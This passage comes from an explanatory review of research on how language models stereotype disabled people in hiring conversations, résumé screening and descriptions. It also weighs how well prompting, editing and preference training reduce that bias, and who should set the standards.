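The candidate was blind, was autistic, had cerebral palsy or had no disability. Some profiles also gave a gender (man, woman or transgender). Some gave a nationality in American settings or a caste in Indian settings. The caste was either Brahmin, which is historically privileged, or Dalit, which has long faced severe discrimination. There were 47 profiles, and each model wrote five conversations for each combination of profile and occupation, for a total of 2,820.

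The researchers then looked for eight kinds of harm. The table shows how often five of them occurred, averaged over the six models.

| Metric | What it covers | Conversations |
|---|---|---|
| One-size-fits-all ableism | Assuming that everyone with a disability has the same traits or needs | 90% |
| Infantilisation | Doubting the candidate's competence or independence | see below |
| Technoableism | Treating technology as a way to fix or overcome the disability | see below |
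| Anticipated ableism | Giving weight to prejudice that others might have | see below |
| Ability saviourism | Offering help that the candidate hasn't asked for | 90% |
| Inspiration porn | Admiring the candidate because of their identity | 46% |
| Superhumanisation | Crediting the candidate's identity with extraordinary abilities | 66% |
| Tokenism | Valuing the candidate mainly for diversity | 65% |

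The other three average 71%, 82% and 92%, but the paper is inconsistent about which figure belongs to which. For example, every Llama conversation contained infantilisation according to the text, but technoableism according to a table.

Managers written by DeepSeek worried that "some parents or students might be unsure about a blind teacher". Those written by Gemini thought an autistic developer might write "bug-free code". The models superhumanised autistic candidates the most, and they called teachers inspiring more often than they did developers.

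At least one of the eight harms appeared in 99.7% of the conversations about disabled candidates, compared with 43.3% of the 60 baseline conversations. The paper's figure of up to 58 times more harm for disabled candidates comes from tokenism. Judging by the published percentages, tokenism occurred in about 58% of conversations when the profile gave only a disability and in none of the baseline conversations. Although that difference is large, dividing by zero gives no meaningful ratio, so the figure of 58 times must depend on a small value substituted for the zero.

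Adding other marginalised identities made some harms more common. For disabled Dalit women and transgender people, tokenism rose to about 88%, and inspiration porn rose from 45% to about 68%. GPT-4.1 tended to describe hardship as a qualification, and wrote that one Dalit candidate's resilience "translates into persistence and problem-solving skills". Model-written profiles of Black women and disabled people contain the same praise for resilience.

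The 99.7% figure is less informative than it looks. The profiles contained little except the candidate's identity, age and experience, so the managers had little else to discuss. Some of the metrics are also strict. For example, an offer of assistive technology counts as ability saviourism unless the candidate has expressed a need for it, and none of these profiles mentioned one. Yet American disability law generally requires employers to make reasonable accommodations, and a manager who never mentioned them would hardly be better. The baseline wasn't neutral either, because it specified that the candidate had no disability, and some managers remarked that this would save money on accommodations.

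The coding was careful, and its checks came closer to a proper validation than those in most studies that use an AI grader. Four experts with disabilities helped refine the definitions, and three researchers practised on 60 conversations until their agreement, corrected for chance, reached 0.71. GPT-5 then coded most of the conversations. On conversations held back for a final test, its macro F1, a score from 0 to 1 that is lowered by both missed cases and false alarms, ranged from 0.78 to 0.88 across the eight metrics.

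Existing safety tools mostly look for hostility, and the managers were polite, so the tools missed much of this. The researchers ran the conversations through OpenAI's moderation tool, Microsoft's Azure AI Content Safety, Google's Perspective and the open-source classifier Detoxify. None of the four scored any conversation above 0.3, the threshold for flagging. A fifth tool, which other researchers had built to detect covert harms such as casteism, flagged some conversations, but far fewer than the eight metrics did.

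### Does mentioning a disability change who gets chosen?

The eight metrics describe how the managers talk, which may have little to do with whom they hire. Glazko, Mohammed and colleagues (2024) tested selection directly in *Identifying and Improving Disability Bias in GPT-Based Resume Screening*. They took a computer science graduate student's real résumé and added four disability-related items: a leadership award, a scholarship, a place on a panel and membership of a student organisation. GPT-4 then ranked the longer résumé against the original for a research job at a software company.

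The longer résumé had everything the original had and more, but GPT-4 ranked it first in only 15 of 60 trials. There were ten trials for each version:

| Disability named in the added items | Ranked first, out of 10 |
|---|---|
| Autism | 0 |
| Deafness | 1 |
| Depression | 2 |
| Cerebral palsy | 2 |
| Blindness | 5 |
| "Disability" in general | 5 |

GPT-4's explanations resemble the portrayals in generated profiles. It used "research" and "experience" less often for the longer résumés, although they listed the same research and experience as the shorter ones, and it mentioned diversity more than twice as often. It used "commendable" 30 times, always about the longer résumé and usually just before a criticism.

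The ranking of disabilities is unreliable because the study used only one résumé, one job and ten trials per version. The added items also combined disability with advocacy, and GPT-4's output listed a "slight deviation towards advocacy work" as a drawback. Glazko and colleagues found that extra awards unrelated to disability didn't lower the résumé's ranking, but a fairer control would have added equivalent items about another cause, such as an award from an environmental group. GPT-4 is also now several generations old.

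*The Impact of Disability Disclosure on Fairness and Bias* (Kamruzzaman and Kim, 2025) tested disability disclosure without any mention of advocacy. Five small models chose among three candidates with the same name, gender, race and qualifications. One candidate had ticked "yes" on a disability form, one had ticked "no", and one had declined to answer. All five models chose the candidate without a disability most often, in all 16 occupations. One explanation generated by Mistral 7B was that having no disability "suggests he has built a career without needing accommodations" and might make him more confident.

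With no neutral answer allowed, a slight preference could again decide nearly every choice. The result shows the direction of the bias but gives little evidence of how much the bias matters when candidates also differ in skill.

Wang, Shen and Thaler provide that information. Besides comparing models before and after alignment training, they measured how much disability counts against everything else on a résumé. Their 20 aligned models included GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and each made 70,800 choices between two candidates with different qualifications across 177 occupations. On average, being disabled changed the logarithm of a candidate's odds by −0.066. For two equally qualified candidates, the disabled one's chance of winning would be:

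e^(−0.066) / (1 + e^(−0.066)) ≈ 0.48

A 48% chance instead of 50% is a small disadvantage, similar to having about six months less education, and a few of the models favoured disabled candidates. A meta-analysis of fictitious applications to real employers found that disabled applicants received 41% fewer positive responses, a much larger disadvantage. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the models had to choose one of two people, while an employer can ignore both. Still, the models in this study appear less biased against disabled applicants than employers are. Employers differ from one another, but if many of them came to use the same few models, an applicant would face the same small penalty at each one.

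A bias found in old models can even run in the opposite direction in newer ones. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) sent paired résumés to 14 models and found that the direction of racial bias reversed between the 2023 and 2024 models. Disability bias could also have reversed since the GPT-4 résumé test.

### Does the wording change the decision?

In these experiments, the model is told that a candidate is disabled and then makes a decision about them. The experiments don't show whether a stereotyped description harms someone more than a plain one. Two studies come closer to testing this, but neither includes disability.

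In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) had five models, including GPT-4o-mini, estimate salaries from 2,484 résumés. Each résumé had male and female versions with the same work history, education and skills, but the male versions contained agentic descriptions and the female versions communal ones, like those in reference letters. The average estimate was 1% to 2.8% higher for men, depending on the model and whether it acted as an ordinary recruiter or a senior expert.

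To separate the effect of the descriptions from that of gender, the researchers varied the two independently in 300 of the résumés, using four models in both recruiter roles. The agentic descriptions raised the estimated salary in all eight combinations of model and role. A man's name, title and pronouns raised it significantly in only four, where they accounted for roughly a third to three fifths of the gap. A woman whose résumé used the "male" wording would therefore recover much of the difference.

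The descriptions differed in content as well as style, so this result is weaker evidence that wording affects decisions than it looks. In the published example, the woman is a "people manager" and the man a "technical lead". These are different jobs, and the second may pay more. Changing only "decisive" to "empathetic" would be a better test of style.

In *Bias in the Tails*, Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) followed wording from one model to the next. Four models wrote nearly a million short summaries of résumés that differed only in the applicant's name, which suggested one of eight combinations of race and gender. Each summary had three factual sentences and a fourth that evaluated the applicant's fit for the job. Average length and sentiment hardly varied with the name, and the facts stayed much the same, but the evaluations occasionally differed. For the same applicant for a chief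 executive job, Llama 3.1 wrote of "the ability to direct staff" under an Asian woman's name and only of "staff management" under a Black man's.

Two models then scored applicants from 1 to 10. The summaries almost always left out names and gendered pronouns, so the models could base their scores only on the wording. The next table shows how often the eight versions of an applicant received scores at least two points apart.

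| What the judge read | GPT-4o-mini as judge | Gemma as judge |
|---|---|---|
| The résumé, with the name | 5.4% | 8.1% |
| The evaluative sentence only | 14.0% | 20.6% |
| The whole summary | 5.9% | 8.3% |

Small changes in an evaluation can move an applicant's score, but including the factual sentences largely corrects for this. The evaluative sentences did not consistently help or hurt any group. Most of the variation in wording didn't come from the names either. In 72% to 88% of the cases where changing the name produced an unusually large difference in wording, rerunning the model with the same name did too. Nghiem and colleagues still consider this unfair to the individual, since an applicant may lose an interview because of an arbitrary choice of words. An audit that compared only group averages would not detect this.

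Disability might produce a more consistent effect, because the differences in wording are larger and mostly go in one direction. A researcher could test this by changing one sentence in a summary of Dana Reyes's career. "Despite being blind, she won three major cases" and "She won three major cases, reading the exhibits in braille" describe the same disability and success. If judges scored her lower after reading the first sentence, the wording would be the cause. Human recruiters would need to read both versions as well, since a model judge may overlook the same things as the model that wrote the summary.

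## Can prompts, editing or training make the writing less stereotyped?

Users can reword a prompt or edit the answer, and developers can change the model's training. Each approach has reduced stereotypes in at least one experiment. But prompts and editing have also widened the gaps between groups in some tests, and some remedies remove mention of the disability along with the stereotype.

### Names and interviews instead of labels

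Lutz and colleagues compared nine types of prompt for telling a model whom to imitate. Some addressed the model directly ("You are a Hispanic woman"), some asked it to think of such a person, and some contained a short interview in which the person stated their gender and ethnicity before describing themselves. The prompts identified the person by a plain description, by labelled categories such as "gender", or only by a title and surname, such as Ms. Garcia.

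For each type of prompt, the study used the Marked Words method to count the words typical of each group. The table shows the average count, calculated from the study's regression results for self-descriptions and social media bios combined.

| Model | Plain description | Name | Direct instruction | Interview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 23.1 | 4.2 | 19.3 | 4.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 19.0 | 4.7 | 16.5 | 4.9 |
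| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.2 | 2.0 | 7.0 | 0.9 |
| OLMo 2 32B | 6.3 | 0.7 | 4.3 | 0.5 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 5.3 | 0.8 | 4.3 | 0.8 |

Prompting with a name instead of a description, or with an interview instead of a direct instruction, reduced the count by at least 70% in all five models. The share of self-descriptions with stereotyped words, such as "resilience" for Black personas and "faith" for Middle Eastern ones, also fell significantly in every model.

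Using names may reduce stereotyping partly by hiding the identity. One model turned Mr. Jeanbaptiste, whose surname was meant to suggest a Black American, into a history enthusiast from Paris. If a name fails to signal the identity, the model is unlikely to produce stereotypes about it. The interview is more interesting because it states the identity openly and still produces fewer marked words. However, Gemma 3 often dropped the role and answered as an AI, in some conditions every time, and the researchers excluded those answers.

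Names can't signal most disabilities, since the name "Dana Reyes" doesn't show whether she can see. The closest substitute would be a passing detail, such as a screen reader, but that would put equipment into every text. An interview could mention blindness as easily as ethnicity. Lutz and colleagues tested only race and gender, so it isn't known whether the interview format would also reduce the use of words like "despite" and "inspiring".

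### Does it help to ask for no stereotypes?

For *Auditing Disability Representation in Vision-Language Models*, Panda, Yadav and Malviya (2026) showed 15 models 200 artificial but realistic pictures of people. They asked for a description of each person, first without mentioning disability and then "considering they may have" one of nine types of disability. When told that an office worker might have a mental health condition, one model described the person as "withdrawn and tense", although the picture was the same.

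The researchers then added an instruction that the description should be "factual and neutral, avoiding assumptions, stereotypes or character judgments". An AI grader compared each description with the one that didn't mention disability. The table shows the percentage of descriptions in which the grader found unsupported speculation, and the percentage that scored at least 5% worse on regard, the measure of how a text makes its subject look.

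| Model | Speculation before | Speculation after | Lower regard before | Lower regard after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 39 | 4 | 91 | 84 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 41 | 1 | 83 | 54 |
| Grok 4 | 37 | 1 | 82 | 50 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 43 | 12 | 88 | 80 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 94 | 32 | 77 | 68 |

The instruction greatly reduced speculation. Words such as "brave" and "inspiring" were already uncommon, and they almost disappeared. For Gemini and Grok, the share of worse regard scores fell to about what chance would produce. Claude's descriptions still scored worse in 84% of pairs, so they may have kept a less obvious difference in tone. The regard classifier could also be reacting to the mention of a disability, as sentiment tools do.

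The human check of the grader is weaker than the abstract suggests. According to the abstract, annotators with lived experience of disability validated the grader, but the appendix describes two annotators, one who had worked with accessibility technology and one sighted language researcher.

Asking a model to be factual also suits some tasks better than others. When a model writes about a picture or a care record, it can follow the instruction by saying only what the source supports. In a short story it has to invent the character's life, so "Be factual and neutral" doesn't help it decide whether a blind character should have a guide dog.

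Wan and Chang had less success with a fairness instruction when models wrote biographies, reference letters and reviews of professors. The instruction reduced the differences in agentic language between groups in five of nine tests and increased them in four. They tested three models, and newer ones may follow such an instruction better.

### Rewriting the answer

Wan and Chang also tried editing the finished text. Their classifier finds the communal sentences, and the model rewrites only those to make them more agentic. The next table compares this selective rewriting with the fairness instruction. Each group's score is the percentage of agentic sentences minus the percentage of communal ones. The table gives the variance in this score between groups, averaged over comparisons by gender, by race and by both. A variance of zero would mean that the groups had the same score.

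| Model and text | Original | Fairness instruction | Selective rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, biographies | 65.8 | 29.9 | 33.3 |
| GPT-3.5, reviews | 43.3 | 37.6 | 19.3 |
| GPT-3.5, letters | 32.7 | 39.1 | 19.6 |
| Mistral, biographies | 42.4 | 33.7 | 26.1 |
| Mistral, reviews | 32.0 | 74.5 | 63.8 |
| Mistral, letters | 33.7 | 86.4 | 22.9 |
| Llama 3, biographies | 33.2 | 85.9 | 38.7 |
| Llama 3, reviews | 60.2 | 9.5 | 73.3 |
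| Llama 3, letters | 44.4 | 33.6 | 13.7 |

Rewriting reduced the variance in six of the nine tests, including all three for letters. The average variance fell from 43 to 35. Variance is a squared quantity, so the typical difference in percentage points shrank by only about a tenth.

Chance could explain much of this. Each test used 96 prompts, or about 12 for each combination of race and gender. For Llama 3's unedited reviews, the variance was 60.2 in this sample but 92.9 in the full benchmark. That gap is larger than any change that rewriting produced.

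In Mistral's reviews, rewriting raised the share of agentic sentences for every group, by 13 to 27 percentage points, but the gap between the highest and lowest groups grew from 12 points to 17. The share rose from 42% to 69% for Black men but only from 38% to 51% for Black women, who had started lower.

The edits can also be superficial. One review of an accounting professor said that, as a Hispanic woman, she brought "a unique perspective" to her classes. The rewrite changed this to "a unique and strategic perspective". The classifier checked for communal language, so the sentence became more agentic but still attributed her perspective to her ethnicity and gender. *To Prefer or to Choose?* (2022) describes an earlier model that rewrites sentences by choosing verbs with the desired agency and power. That approach might work better for stories, where verbs often determine who is in charge.

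*Bias and Fairness in Large Language Models* (2023), a survey of the field, points out that deciding what to rewrite is a value judgement. Wan and Chang treat communal sentences as the ones to correct. But patience with struggling students is a good quality in a professor, and an editor could equally reduce the gap by adding it to the reviews of men.

### Disabled readers compare two editors

*Identifying, Explaining, and Correcting Ableist Language with AI*, presented at the 2026 CHI conference on human-computer interaction, is the most direct test of editing to correct ableist language. In the first part, disabled people marked ableist phrases in seven short stories by GPT-4o, explained the problem and suggested corrections. The researchers merged these responses into one annotation per story, including any phrase that at least two people had marked for a similar reason. They also had GPT-4o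 find, explain and correct the ableist language in the same stories.

Just over 100 other disabled people then judged both versions, believing an AI had produced both. They agreed with each version 72.3% of the time. Overall, 43.9% preferred GPT-4o's version, 23.4% preferred the human one, and 32.7% had no preference. In six of the seven stories, they rated the human version slightly higher for finding ableist phrases. They rated GPT-4o's version higher for corrections, also in six of the seven.

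Participants liked GPT-4o's version because it was concise, consistent and easy to read. They valued the human version for its emotional depth, knowledge of disability culture and basis in experience. A story about an autistic programmer called Emma shows the difference. GPT-4o changed her "exceptional focus and pattern-recognition skills" to "keen focus and problem-solving skills", which removes a stereotype but leaves the plot unchanged. In another sentence, impressed colleagues gather to learn from her approach. In the human version, she offers to teach them. This edit changes who acts, which a filter for particular words would never do.

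The result doesn't show that GPT-4o edits better than a disabled editor. The human version combined many people's views, and participants criticised it for being wordy and for corrections that didn't match its explanations. Merging probably caused both problems. GPT-4o had also drafted the merged explanations and corrections, which the researchers then edited against the original answers. A single experienced disabled editor would have been a stronger competitor.

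Encouragingly, GPT-4o could find problems in stories it had written, so a writing tool could check its own drafts. It would still miss anything the model doesn't classify as ableist.

Several participants objected to editing that went too far. One Deaf reader wrote that removing the mention of deafness "diminished the story's nuanced portrayal of the character's experience". A reader with a mental health condition complained of "changing the language rather than confronting what people are actually going through". Participants also wanted a choice of corrections and pointed out that a story may include ableism to criticise it.

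*The "10th Juror"* (2026), a system for finding bias in Dutch policy documents, has an editing prompt that guards against some of this. The model must make the smallest possible edit, add no new facts and keep the existing ones unless their wording is the problem. Under these rules, "Despite being blind, Dana Reyes won the case" could become "Dana Reyes, who is blind, won the case", but not "Dana Reyes won the case". The rules are less useful when the stereotype is in the plot, because making it Emma's decision to teach would add a fact.

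### Changing the training

Published attempts to train models to portray disabled people better seem to be rare. Panda and colleagues trained models on disability using direct preference optimisation (DPO), in which the model learns from pairs of texts with one marked as better. Hu and colleagues reduced bias between political groups by filtering posts out of the training data, but they didn't cover disability.

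They took 1,045 photographs of single people and generated two captions for each, one neutral and one that took a possible disability into account. If the AI grader found speculation, a stereotype or pity in the second caption, the neutral one became the preferred answer. For each pair, DPO minimises this quantity:

loss = −ln σ(β × [ln(π(*w*) / π₀(*w*)) − ln(π(*l*) / π₀(*l*))])

In this formula, *w* is the preferred text and *l* is the rejected one. π is the model's current probability of producing a text, and π₀ is its probability before this training. The function σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1, and β controls how strongly the model responds. The loss falls as the preferred text becomes more likely and the rejected one less likely.

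Panda and colleagues tested this on two small models, with two and three billion parameters. The training reduced speculation more than the instruction did, and the grader no longer found any stereotypes or pity. But the same grader had chosen the training examples, so the models may partly have learned to write text that it rates well.

The larger problem is that the model learns whatever distinguishes the preferred texts from the rejected ones, because nothing in the formula refers to stereotypes. In these pairs, the preferred caption never mentioned disability, which is reasonable when the photograph shows no sign of one. But a model trained the same way on profiles would learn to leave out Dana's blindness.

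A better set of pairs would include some in which both texts mention the disability but treat it differently. It would also include pairs in which only one text mentions it, with that text being better in some cases and worse in others, so that the model learns to judge from the task whether to mention it. Alignment training may already be one source of the excessive praise, and pairs chosen by people who like inspiring stories would add to it.

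### What should the writing look like instead?

If a model wrote exactly the same text about everyone, it would erase disability, which Kim and colleagues treat as a harm alongside pity and glorification. Their evaluators rated the prompts about erasure 4.55 out of 5 for harmfulness on average, among the highest ratings of any category, but agreed only a little more than chance on which answers to those prompts were harmful (a kappa of 0.18). Copying how disabled people write online isn't a good target either, because many of the Reddit posts that Bombieri and colleagues collected were requests for help, and a model trained to match them would make almost every disabled character miserable.

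An alternative standard is whether the disability is relevant to the task. Panda and colleagues cite the style guide of the National Center on Disability and Journalism, which recommends mentioning a disability only when it matters to the story. To test this, a developer would need tasks that people have sorted by whether a mention is necessary, optional or out of place. Travel directions for Dana probably need to take her blindness into account, while a summary of her court record doesn't. The test would count both unnecessary mentions and missing ones. The standard is hardest to apply when the user has already mentioned the disability, because it may be unclear whether they want it in the text. Similarly, Panda and colleagues left relevance out of their scoring because their own prompts introduced the disability.

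Variety is a different standard because it can only be judged across many outputs. Suppose a model gives a guide dog to half of its blind characters, and a developer decides that one in ten would be right. An editor who sees one story can't tell whether to remove its dog, so the only fair rule would be to remove four out of five dogs at random. It is easier to vary the characters before writing, for example by drawing their job, family, equipment and attitude to blindness from lists. The developer would need evidence about real blind people to write those lists, and would have to compare hundreds of stories to see whether they worked.

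When a text is about a real person, their preference should usually count for more than either of these. Dana might want her conference biography to mention her blindness because she campaigns for accessible courts, or she might want to leave it out. She might even like being called inspiring. The model would have to ask her or let her state her wishes, which is simple when she is the user. A recruiter or social worker writing about her may not know what she wants, and a company that stored such preferences would be storing sensitive information about her disability. A fictional character has no preferences, so readers have to judge the text instead.

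### Who decides?

Disabled people bear the harm, but there is also a practical reason to have them set and test the standard, which is that they notice things others miss. In the study by Kim and colleagues, a fifth person settled cases on which two evaluators disagreed. This person had experience provoking harmful output from models but no lived experience of disability, and noticed fewer subtle harms than evaluators who had the relevant disability. The researchers also dropped any proposed category of harm that disabled contributors didn't recognise as meaningful, however easy it was to measure.

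Cost need not prevent this. Participants in the second part of the CHI study received $6 for a 20-minute survey, or $18 an hour. At that rate, paying three disabled readers to spend two minutes on each of 1,000 pairs of profiles would cost $1,800 for 100 hours of work. Finding the right people is harder. Kim and colleagues recruited workshop participants through a network of disabled employees, which leaves out people without jobs, and none of the researchers was Deaf or hard of hearing. The participants in the CHI study were all graduates, and its researchers warn against expecting disabled people to keep correcting everyone else's language, even for pay.

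Even well-chosen readers will disagree. In the first part of the CHI study, agreement on which sentences were ableist ranged from a kappa of 0.18 for the mobility and autism stories to 0.40 for the intellectual disability story. A majority vote would produce a clear rule, but it would ignore the minority, who might be the people with that disability.

Person-first wording is a reasonable default that can go wrong. Panda and colleagues use it throughout because they consider it the least harmful choice when they don't know a community's preference. The Dutch editing prompt also recommends it "where appropriate". But the phrase "a talented software engineer with autism" was criticised in the CHI study's human annotation, and most autistic American adults in the survey mentioned earlier preferred terms like "autistic person". An editor that always applied the default would therefore replace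 the wording most of them prefer. One Deaf participant objected to any such rule: "Stop trying to force people to use one set of 'acceptable' language".

Kim and colleagues suggest separating outputs that a model should never produce from those that depend on preference. A model should never tell a blind cook to touch a hot pan, for example, and a developer can test for this with a fixed rule. The choice between "autistic lawyer" and "lawyer with autism" depends on preference, so a model could use the person's own wording when it is available and otherwise the wording their community usually prefers. This would require a separate default for each disability and language.
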